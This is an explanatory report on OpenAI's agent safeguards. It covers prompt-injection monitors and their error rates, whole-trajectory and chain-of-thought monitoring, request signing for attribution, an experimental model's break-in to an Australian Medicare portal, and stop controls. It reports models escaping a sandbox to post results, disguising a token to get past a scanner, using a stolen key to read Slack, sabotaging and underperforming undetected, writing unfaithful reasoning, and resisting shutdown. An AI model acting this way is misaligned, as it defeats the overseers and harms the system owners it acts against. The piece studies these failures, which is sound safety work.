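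Operator's first defence against attacks was the model's own resistance to them. OpenAI tested this with 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions. The model was susceptible to 62% of them without any protection and to 47% with protective instructions alone. The final model was still susceptible to 23%, or about seven of the 31. OpenAI reviewed these by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

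A separate model monitored Operator's screen and paused the task if it detected a possible attack. The user then saw a warning and chose whether to continue. In OpenAI's example, the monitor caught an attack after Operator opened an inbox containing an email addressed to it, with instructions to fill in a survey.

OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attempted attacks from its red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 76 of them (99% recall). OpenAI described the missed attack as borderline and said it had not worked on Operator. Nine in ten of the monitor's warnings were correct (90% precision), which implies about eight false alarms.

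The test used only 77 attacks, so the monitor's true recall on attacks of this kind could be as low as 93%, and it may be lower still for attacks OpenAI hasn't seen. After red teamers made new discoveries in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This suggests that the monitor would have missed about one attack in five before the update.

The monitor also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about 0.34%. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one rises to about 6.5% over a 20-screen task and about 29% over a 100-screen task (1 − (1 − 46/13,704)^100). In practice, false alarms probably cluster, so someone who subscribes to computer security newsletters might get them daily while someone who only orders groceries might never see one.

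The monitor's precision would also be lower in everyday use than the 90% measured in the test, because attacks are much rarer there. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the monitor would almost certainly catch it, but it would also flag about 34 harmless screens, so only about one warning in 35 would be real. A user who has dismissed 20 false warnings may well dismiss the real one too. Because the monitor leaves the final decision to the user, it depends on the user's attention, just as confirmations do.

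### Later defences against prompt injection

ChatGPT agent had several automated monitors and filters, which OpenAI said it could update rapidly as it learned of new attacks. It published no recall or false-alarm figures for them, so outsiders can't tell whether they worked better than Operator's monitor. It did publish how well the model resisted attacks in the visual browser without their help:

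| Test | Operator, first version | Operator, o3 version | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would first have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse than the second Operator at protecting data. Its connectors also gave it access to more of the user's data, so protecting that data depended more on the monitors and the other protections.

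Newer models resist these attacks much better. In OpenAI's own test of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it failed about one-eighteenth as often. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, got less favorable results using 1,810 attacks from its own collection. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. Gray Swan's estimate is more relevant to the risk from a persistent attacker, who can plant many versions of the same attack.

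### Monitoring whole sequences of actions

Operator's monitor checked the screen for attacks, but an agent can also cause trouble through a series of steps that each look harmless. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes OpenAI encountering this problem with a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, and a limited number of OpenAI staff were using it under monitoring.

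In one case, OpenAI asked the model to improve on a public benchmark for training small language models and to post its results only on the company's Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its result. Earlier models had given up on that step.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it disguised a login token so the scanner would no longer recognise it. It described what it was doing both to the user and in its chain of thought. The chain of thought was clear, but a person or an automated system still had to read it in time to stop the model.

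OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor intervened.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reported that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, but gave no number, and it rated everything they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out before running. OpenAI's rating may be fair, since the machine was probably easy to restart, but a user whose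 computer was harder to restore would have wanted to know about the command.

OpenAI then restored limited access. When it published the post, it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. It had deliberately made the first version of the monitor cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt people less often.

### Wider monitoring after the Hugging Face incident

The post appeared the day after OpenAI detected the later activity in the Hugging Face incident. The incident, in which agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring had focused on internal use of its most advanced models and on their main training runs, and did not cover every training run or other session in which a model used tools.

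In August OpenAI extended monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. Small detectors first check the model's internal activity at every token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful AI systems, which examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues mentioned inspecting a model's internal activity as an alternative to relying on its written reasoning, but the methods were at an early stage.

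OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system flags a concern, which is the same amount of time the long-running model took to find the weakness in its sandbox.

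The staged design also keeps down the cost of monitoring, a main concern in the white paper. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. If a task uses $10 of computing, monitoring adds about $2, whereas rereading everything with the same model could add another $10. Even so, skipping monitoring would save enough to tempt a competitor.

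OpenAI's customers now have a version of this system too. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. OpenAI explains in the help page *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* that the system pauses or ends a conversation in ChatGPT, Codex or the API if an Astra model may have misread its instructions when handling sensitive data or making destructive changes. OpenAI adds that a pause doesn't necessarily mean the agent made a mistake, and asks the user to review what the agent did.

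These pauses resemble those of Operator's monitor, but they cover the agent's own errors as well as attacks, which is closer to the monitoring the white paper describes. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for them. The wider coverage also makes the white paper's privacy concern more pressing, because an automated system now checks every Astra session where the agent uses tools, including sessions that involve medical letters or bank statements. The safety overview announces the monitoring but doesn't discuss privacy.

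### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

While OpenAI was extending its monitoring, its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than earlier ones. In September, OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from the model's chain of thought.

OpenAI measured this by having Astra do a task and asking a second model, the monitor, about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI gave Astra a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to detect whether Astra was trying to cheat on a coding task. The score rewards a monitor both for catching misbehaviour and for not flagging innocent behaviour.

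OpenAI ran the tests with three kinds of monitor:

| What the monitor could see | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most lengths |

The last row matters most for OpenAI's customers because the monitor that checks their Astra sessions sees everything. The improvement in the middle row is partly real, since Astra's final answers were more open in some tests about what had influenced them. But in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less well.

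Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought are shorter and sometimes almost empty, so they often lack the evidence the monitor needs. The concern in the 2023 paper was that written reasoning would become too long for people to follow, but here the monitor has too little to read. When Astra reasons at length, most of the difference from Sol disappears.

In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor than Sol even when it wrote as much. One test involved destructive actions, and the other involved health questions in which OpenAI introduced a patient's opinion. OpenAI's change influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in the chain of thought looked independent of that change. This is the unfaithful reasoning that Shavit and colleagues had warned about. A user who read such an explanation would find it sensible and have no reason to suspect another influence.

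Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI told several models how to write their reasoning, for example using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 only 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI asked a trivia question and told the models to think about something else. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. OpenAI regards this control as undesirable because a model that can control what it writes in its reasoning could, in principle, write something misleading.

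### How much the decline matters

OpenAI released Astra anyway because it found the model more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In a simulation based on 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, the monitor flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one case, the monitor flagged Astra for taking a login key from a running service and using it to read Slack messages, when the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications.

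OpenAI judged misbehaviour in this comparison by reading the chain of thought, so if Astra's reasoning reveals less, some of the drop from 73 to 34 could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Other tests don't have this problem because they measure what the model did. For example, after auto-review refused a request, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra is probably better behaved than Sol, but the simulation may overstate the difference.

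OpenAI also tested Astra after telling it to avoid detection. Astra could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitor detecting it, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text, so misbehaviour that requires long written reasoning should still be visible. In one set of sabotage tests, OpenAI gave a monitor access to everything and tuned it to miss as little as possible, and it caught nearly every attempt. Such a monitor would also raise more false alarms, which makes it difficult to use on millions of ordinary sessions.

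The cause of the change is uncertain. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning in the hope of avoiding training the chain of thought directly, and it is fairly confident that it didn't do so to any significant extent with Astra. It has noticed that Astra's control over its reasoning increased along with its ability to do tasks without writing any reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the reasoning it does write becomes a less reliable record of how it solved the problem.

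Some outside experts were more concerned about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These pass information through the same layers of the network several times, so a model can do more work before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read their models' reasoning at all. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, but this doesn't address the worry about other companies' models.

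Gizmodo notes that several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote a 2025 paper that described monitoring the chain of thought as valuable but "fragile". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring.

A standard would also help with the competitive pressure that Shavit and colleagues described. A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may have to give up some speed or capability, and it will be more willing to do so if its competitors must too. OpenAI has said it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is investigating whether future training can reverse the change, as well as alternatives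 such as monitoring the model's internal activity. These alternatives might let OpenAI oversee a model that writes down very little, but they would not by themselves give users a readable explanation.

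## Can an agent's action be traced to the person or company behind it?

OpenAI can monitor what its agents do, but a website's owner sees only the requests an agent sends to the site. If those requests cause damage, the owner needs to know whom to contact. Attributability, the sixth practice on the 2023 list, would let the owner find out.

Shavit and colleagues propose tracing an agent's actions to the person or company behind it for harm that neither the user nor the deployer can realistically be expected to prevent. Their example is a criminal who uses an agent to scam a stranger. A criminal who expects the victim to trace the scam back to them may decide not to try it.

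### An identifier for each agent

Under the proposal, every running agent would have its own identifier, similar to a business registration, containing information about the user it acts for. The identifier could also include the model, the model's certifications if it has any, and the data centre and chip it runs on. The data centre might sign the agent's outputs so that outsiders could check these details. If the agent uses a bank account, the authorities could find the person behind it by tracking access to the account.

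Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional and allow anonymity in many circumstances, because a universal identifier would make it easy to spy on how people use AI. With one, someone who asked an agent to read about an illness or compare divorce lawyers would leave their name on every site it visited. In high-stakes dealings, such as those involving private data or money, the other party could demand the identifier before proceeding, so a bank could turn away an anonymous agent.

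The people with the most to hide have the strongest reason to fake an identifier. Shavit and colleagues compare this to the pressure on identity checks in finance and say that making the system robust may be an important challenge. A weak system could be worse than none, since a criminal could copy an honest user's identifier and shift the blame to that user.

Even a robust identifier helps only people who can ask for it. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* acknowledges that someone whose computer is hacked with an agent's help cannot, and says such cases may need other approaches.

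### How ChatGPT agent signs its requests

Websites have long had two ways to recognise automated visitors, and neither is reliable. A browser sends a line of text with its name and version, but any program can send the same text. When Willison looked at a request from ChatGPT agent in August 2025, this line identified the visitor as Chrome. Companies can also publish the internet addresses their software uses, but DataDome, which sells bot protection, calls this a legacy approach.

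According to DataDome, OpenAI introduced a better method on 25 July 2025, eight days after launching ChatGPT agent. It adds a cryptographic signature to each request, using a web standard called HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). The method needs a pair of keys. OpenAI keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, and anyone can check the result with the public key. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, a help page for website operators, shows that the agent's successor still uses this method. It works as follows:

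1. The agent prepares a request, for example to open a page on a shop's website.
2. OpenAI's software signs selected parts of the request with the private key.
3. It adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a request. Signature-Agent contains the address https://chatgpt.com, Signature-Input lists the parts that OpenAI signed, and Signature contains the signature itself.
4. The website downloads OpenAI's public keys from a fixed address on chatgpt.com and picks the one that matches the key ID in the request.
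5. The website reassembles the signed parts and checks them against the signature. If anyone has altered one of those parts, the check fails.

In the request that Willison captured, the signature covered the website's name, the type of request, the path to the page and the Signature-Agent header. It also covered a random value and the start and end times of the exactly one-hour period in which it was valid. Because the signature covered the website's name, a dishonest site couldn't reuse it to pose as ChatGPT agent on another site. A site that keeps a record of the random values it has seen can also reject a copied request.

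The signature didn't cover search terms in the web address or the contents of a form. A shop could therefore use it to confirm that OpenAI's agent had contacted its payment page, but not how much the agent had offered to pay. An encrypted connection normally protects those details on the way to the site.

Engineers at the ticket seller SeatGeek list several easy mistakes in checking signatures, such as including the search terms in the path. They found mismatches by comparing their results with those of software from Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites. OpenAI says that Cloudflare, Akamai, HUMAN and Vercel check the signatures automatically, so most site owners can avoid this work.

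Shavit and colleagues asked whether society could identify agents by adapting existing systems, such as the certificate authorities that verify websites' identities. OpenAI's method does this indirectly. A website that downloads the keys over an encrypted connection relies on an ordinary web certificate to confirm it has reached the real chatgpt.com, so nobody had to set up a new registry of agents.

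### What a signature leaves out

A valid signature is strong evidence that a request came from OpenAI's service, since forging one would require the private key. But the signature contains nothing about the user, and the key ID doesn't distinguish one agent from another. The same ID appears in Willison's request, SeatGeek's code and the sample in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*.

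If a ticket site received 500 signed requests for the same concert within a minute, they could come from 500 fans or from one tout with several accounts, and the signatures would look equally valid. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning end users can control it, so the site knows a person may be behind each request but not which person. A signature also doesn't show whether the agent is behaving well, because a hijacked agent still signs its requests.

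OpenAI has built about half of what the white paper proposed. The signature identifies the company, but only OpenAI can link the request to a user's account. A website with a complaint could give OpenAI the time and random value from a request, but OpenAI would need to have kept matching records and be willing to use them. This is a good compromise for ordinary browsing, because the site knows which company to contact and the user's name stays private.

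Sites that handle money or private data usually also need to know who the user is, and they can find out without a new kind of identifier. They can require the user to log in, and a purchase normally leaves a card number and a delivery address. The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work couldn't sign in to websites or pay when it launched, so it couldn't do most of the things for which a site would want a name. Once OpenAI allowed signed-in tasks in August 2026, a site could combine the account, which identifies the customer, with the signature, which shows that an agent was acting for them. Together they come close to the white paper's identifier.

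### Operator and Codex

If DataDome's date is right, Operator did not sign its requests for its first six months. Castle describes the same signing method for Operator's requests. Operator's name is still in use although the product has been discontinued. Vercel, for example, identifies the cloud browser as "chatgpt-operator".

The AI Agent Index found no way that Codex identifies itself to other computers or to people. When Codex runs on a user's own computer, its requests normally go through the user's internet connection, so a website can trace them towards the user but has no sign that an agent was involved, the reverse of the situation with ChatGPT agent.

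Other people mostly encounter Codex through the code it writes. Git, the most widely used version-control program, records code changes in saved sets called commits and takes the author's name for each one from the computer's settings. Unless someone changes those settings, a commit that Codex makes on the user's computer will list the user as its author.

This is adequate for accountability, because the person who publishes the code should answer for it. A label showing that Codex wrote the change would instead help the project's other programmers look for the kinds of mistakes that agents make. But a label in a commit message is ordinary text that the user can delete and a stranger could add to code that Codex never touched, so it would be poor evidence in a dispute, though useful among honest colleagues. Inside a company, Codex's event logs are a better record of which employee asked for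 what.

### Who should answer for the harm

Tracing an action to two parties doesn't settle how they should share the blame, and neither does the white paper's principle that someone should answer for every uncompensated harm. Shavit and colleagues say the division may depend on the setting. When a hospital uses an agent to diagnose patients, more of the responsibility may fall on the doctor who uses it, but perhaps more should fall on the company if it sells the same agent to the public as a personal diagnostic tool.

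The white paper mentions terms of use as one place where the parties could record such a division. These terms can settle whether OpenAI or its customer bears a loss, but they generally can't bind someone who never agreed to them, such as the owner of a website that the agent damages. That owner has to rely on the law and must first find out who sent the agent.

### The Medicare portal case

An incident in Australia in June 2026 is a good test of attributability because no customer could share the blame. OpenAI had trained the model, built the system around it and given it the task, so it held all three of the white paper's roles.

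IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it never intended to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its products. One task was to use published statistics to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the model tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme.

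The model found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It retrieved internal files and aggregate statistics and wrote files to the server. OpenAI says the model did not access individual patients' records.

OpenAI found the break-in during a review of past activity that it began after the Hugging Face incident. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident's impact as "low" and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

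Would any of this have been faster if every request from the model had carried the white paper's identifier, with OpenAI named as the accountable party?

| Stage | Length | What an identifier could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's discovery | Up to 54 days | Services Australia could have traced the requests, if it had noticed them |
| From OpenAI's discovery to its email | At least 29 days | Nothing, because OpenAI already knew |
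| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | Nothing, because the email came from OpenAI |

An identifier could have helped only in the first stage, and Services Australia hadn't noticed anything to trace. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the break-in, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An identifier would have been more useful to Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on its servers three days before OpenAI detected that its own agents were involved.

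Identifiers could still have helped Services Australia in two ways. If they had named the model, the portal's firewall could have refused requests from any model that OpenAI hadn't released. And once the Hugging Face attack became public, website owners could have searched their logs for OpenAI's identifier. Instead they had to wait for OpenAI to search its records. By October that search covered about 50 petabytes of data and cost more than $500,000 a day. By then OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations of incidents.

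Both benefits depend on the identifier reaching the website, and OpenAI's account of its models' other visits to Australian government sites suggests that it often wouldn't. Agents collected figures from the Institute of Health and Welfare partly through other companies' browsing and download services, so the institute's logs may point to those companies. At the Victorian health department, agents queried a reporting system with an access key that someone had left exposed, so a log might point to the key's rightful owner. In both cases, the source of the requests could be obscured without forgery.

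A signature mainly helps a well-behaved agent prove who sent it. A missing signature proves little, because people's browsers don't sign their requests either. A site could require signatures from all automated visitors, but to enforce this it would have to tell unsigned agents apart from people, which signatures were supposed to make possible.

### Why OpenAI took a month to tell Australia

Tracing did not cause the month's delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email. Kwon told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him saying that staff saw it as "a technical situation" and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI had already apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

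The first notice also differed from OpenAI's later account. The email of 10 September said the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (passwords, keys and similar login details). A briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. An identifier can show who entered a system, but the owner still has to find out what they took. Services Australia initially relied on OpenAI for much of that information.

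Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised internet use. He said this had allowed the company to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. At that speed, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare break-in by 14 August, about four weeks earlier than it did. The improvement came from faster detection and a new notification policy, and OpenAI can change either when it likes. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged that notifying victims was at their discretion, and would welcome a law requiring it.

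### What Australia did next

By late September it was widely known that OpenAI was behind the break-in, but that had few legal consequences. The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese does not directly answer when a reporter asks whether that is why OpenAI avoided charges.

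This falls short of the white paper's principle, though the harm was small. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the known harm was mainly the time officials spent on the break-in and the loss of the portal while it was offline. If the model had deleted the portal's data, Australia would have known which company was responsible but might still have had trouble holding it to account.

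On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced a new AI safety regulator. The full report remains unpublished. One recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". A court would have to decide which steps are reasonable. Those steps would be close to the baseline of good practice that Shavit and colleagues wanted society to agree on. Without an agreed baseline, companies would have to guess what the law expects.

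The review's proposal on reporting addresses the delay more directly than an identifier would, but it is weaker than some headlines suggest. Albanese told reporters that the recommendations included mandatory reporting, but the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) recommends only that the government "consider" it. The review also recommends exploring protections for developers who report promptly, since a company that expects a penalty for every incident has a reason to keep quiet. The government plans to introduce its AI legislation in 2027 and has not said how quickly a company would have to report.

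## Can a user stop an agent, and what is left half done?

Interruptibility, the seventh practice on the 2023 list, is meant to stop a harmful agent. Finding out who is responsible for the agent doesn't do this. Shavit and colleagues call interruptibility crude but a critical backstop against both accidental and intentional harm.

Users should be able to turn off the whole agent, or stop one kind of action and let the rest continue. For example, if an agent keeps buying overpriced groceries, its user could remove its access to a credit card and still have it compare prices.

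An agent that stops halfway through a task may cause problems. In the white paper's example, a user shuts down an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people and has sent only two invitations. Two people now expect a meeting that the other three haven't heard about. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents always prepare a fallback in advance. This agent could launch a script that, if the agent stops, tells the two invitees that the meeting may not take place. The script would also help if an internet outage crashed the agent, as long as the script ran on a machine that was still connected.

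Longer tasks need more complicated fallbacks. If an agent were stopped halfway through organising a conference, the fallback might involve finding out which speakers had accepted, cancelling hotel rooms and asking for deposits back. Shavit and colleagues recognise that this clean-up may itself need an agent, perhaps a separate one.

Agents can also start sub-agents, and the original user should be able to stop those too. No agent should be able to block or tamper with a shutdown. Developers or deployers may need to make shutting down on request an agent's primary goal, though this may not be feasible when the agent is helping in a life-threatening emergency.

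Sometimes the user is unable or unwilling to stop an agent that is harming others, so Shavit and colleagues want a second party to be able to stop it, either the deployer or the company that runs the data centre or owns the chips. That party might share responsibility for serious, continuing harm it could have halted.

### Stopping a browser agent

Operator's takeover mode let users take control of its remote browser, so they could correct a small mistake, such as a wrong delivery date, without restarting the task. Its watch mode paused the agent if they left a sensitive site.

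ChatGPT agent kept takeover mode, and OpenAI said it didn't collect or store what users typed while they were in control, such as passwords. Users could also interrupt the agent to clarify their instructions or change the task entirely, and it would continue without losing its progress. If a task seemed stuck, they could pause it, ask for a summary, or stop it and receive partial results.

People are more likely to step in if they can redirect the agent. A user with a slight doubt will probably let the agent carry on if stopping it means losing 20 minutes of research, but can act on that doubt if correcting the agent takes only one sentence.

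An agent can still act faster than a user can press stop. If an agent sends an invitation every five seconds and the user takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, two more invitations will go out first. Many users won't be watching at all. The ChatGPT phone app notified them when the agent had finished, which was too late to stop it. A stop button therefore can't replace asking for confirmation before actions that are hard to undo.

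ChatGPT agent's users had limited ways to revoke one kind of access without revoking others. They could disable a connector, such as the one for Gmail, or delete all browsing data and log out of every website with one click. The one-click option was convenient in an emergency, but a user who wanted to end the agent's access to their email and keep it logged in to a grocery shop would have had to log out of the email site by hand.

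ChatGPT Work appears to have offered less control at first, since subscribers complained that they couldn't take over its browser. A user who can stop an agent but can't take over may have to redo the task elsewhere.

### Why code is easier to undo

OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that Codex repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions in its output until the task is complete or the user cancels it. Cancelling Codex usually leaves less to clean up than stopping a browser agent, because Codex can work on a copy of the code.

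In its cloud container, Codex works on a branch, a separate line of changes. The main version stays the same until someone accepts the result. If the user cancels after Codex has edited 12 of 30 files, they can delete the branch or read the diff and keep the useful edits.

Codex is less isolated on the user's own computer, so more depends on the user's habits. OpenAI advises users to give Codex its own branch, to have no unsaved changes when it starts, and to commit often so that they can roll back in small steps. It also tells them to review Codex's work like any other pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into a project.

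There is no such copy of a sent email. When Operator emailed the wrong person in OpenAI's test, the user could apologise but couldn't make the recipient forget the message. A user can reverse a purchase only if the seller agrees to a refund. In both cases the agent has changed something that belongs to another person, and the user needs that person's cooperation to undo it.

Code loses this advantage once it affects a live system. OpenAI suggests using Codex for "deployment retry loops", in which it keeps trying to put software into service. If the user stops it halfway, some servers may be running the new version and others the old one, and throwing away the branch won't fix that. When a script deletes customer records from a live database, the deletion is no easier to undo than sending an email.

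### Long-running Codex tasks

For long jobs, a user can give Codex a goal, such as making a web page load in less than a second, and Codex keeps working until it meets that goal. OpenAI says Codex can work this way for several hours without input, so the user may well be elsewhere when something goes wrong.

Users can pause, resume or clear a goal in Codex. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, interrupting Codex also pauses the goal, so Codex doesn't start the next step as soon as the user stops the current one. Codex continues by itself only after a turn finishes, when no other work is pending and no user message is waiting. If a user sends "wait" during a long test, Codex will handle the message before starting another turn, but the test may finish first.

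A paused goal also stays paused when the user reopens the session, unless they choose to resume it, so someone who returns with an unrelated question won't accidentally restart the old work. *Goal Mode* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, dates this behaviour to version 0.133.0.

A goal can also have a budget. When Codex reaches the budget, it should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and suggest what to do next. This works when nobody is watching, but it caps computing and so limits damage only indirectly, since deleting a folder uses very little computing.

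OpenAI advises users to pause a goal before they lose their connection. That helps someone about to board a plane, but not someone hit by a sudden outage, which is one of the cases the white paper's fallback was meant to cover.

### Parallel agents and scheduled tasks

Codex can divide a job among sub-agents that work in parallel. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, Codex starts them only when the user explicitly asks. By default, no more than six agent threads can be open at once, and sub-agents can't start further sub-agents. These limits make it easier to stop a job, because the user has only a few agents to find, all directly below the main one.

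*codex source dive subagents*, an independent reading of the program's code, describes a tree of named threads that the main agent can message or interrupt. So the user could have Codex stop a sub-agent that is running the wrong test while another keeps checking the documentation.

The documented way to stop a sub-agent is to ask Codex to do it. This is convenient, but it works only if the main agent, a language model, understands the request and acts on it. In the command-line version, users can also switch to a sub-agent's thread to inspect it. The white paper said that cancelling the main task should stop every sub-agent, but OpenAI doesn't explain whether this happens in Codex. OpenAI says that new sub-agents inherit the permissions the user has set during the session, but not whether switching to read-only restricts sub-agents that are already running.

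Codex also has an experimental feature that gives each row of a table to a separate worker. By default, each worker times out after 30 minutes, so a table with 60 rows, processed six at a time, could take five hours.

Scheduled tasks, which Codex calls automations, are harder to supervise. They run unattended, and they don't ask for approval unless a company forbids running without it. The sandbox still applies. OpenAI's *Automations* recommends testing the prompt manually before scheduling it and reviewing the first few results.

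To stop an automation for good, the user has to end both the current run and the schedule. OpenAI explains where to find automations and how to change them, but it doesn't describe a control for pausing or deleting one. The app probably has such a control, and a user could presumably ask Codex to change the schedule. Closing the app prevents project automations from running, including those the user wants to keep.

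Some Codex automations return to the same conversation at intervals. OpenAI advises users to specify in the prompts for these automations when Codex should stop or ask for input, so stopping on time depends on the model's judgement.

A skill, which is a reusable set of instructions, can also create an automation. In OpenAI's example, a skill sets up a recurring task that checks a pull request's status and fixes problems reviewers have found. Some automations start fresh each time they run, so cancelling the conversation that created one presumably wouldn't stop it. Shavit and colleagues asked how deployers could make sure that agents start only sub-agents the user can turn off, and automations raise the same problem.

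Codex can run an automation in a worktree, a separate working copy of the project, which the user can discard after stopping the automation. If the automation runs in the project itself, its unfinished edits may be mixed with the user's own.

### No documented fallback

OpenAI's published descriptions of Operator, ChatGPT agent and Codex don't mention a fallback prepared before the agent starts. The nearest equivalents are ChatGPT agent's partial results and the summary Codex writes when a goal reaches its budget. When Codex processes a table, it also exports each row's status and marks an error on any row whose worker ended without reporting a result.

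All of these inform the user, but the white paper's script would notify the people affected. In the meeting example, the user would learn that two invitations had gone out and would then have to write to both invitees. With 200 invitees, that would be tedious. The agent must also be working well enough to write a summary. If it crashed after the second invitation, the user might not know that anyone was expecting a meeting.

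Codex needs a prepared fallback less than a browser agent that sends messages and makes bookings, because a saved earlier version of the code serves much the same purpose.

An agent could avoid part of this problem by drafting all five invitations, showing them to the user together and sending them only after approval. If the user stopped it before then, there would be nothing to clean up, and a stop could do harm only during the few seconds of sending. Operator already worked somewhat like this, since it asked for confirmation before the final step. But the method fails when one step depends on another person's reply, as when an agent can't choose a room until it knows who is coming.

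Shavit and colleagues also asked whether users should be responsible for making sure an action has a fallback before they approve it. It would be hard to hold users to that standard while the products don't offer any fallbacks to approve.

### Keeping the switch out of the agent's hands

Outside researchers have reported laboratory tests in which OpenAI models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Putting the stop control where the model can't change it is therefore safer than relying on the model to stop when told.

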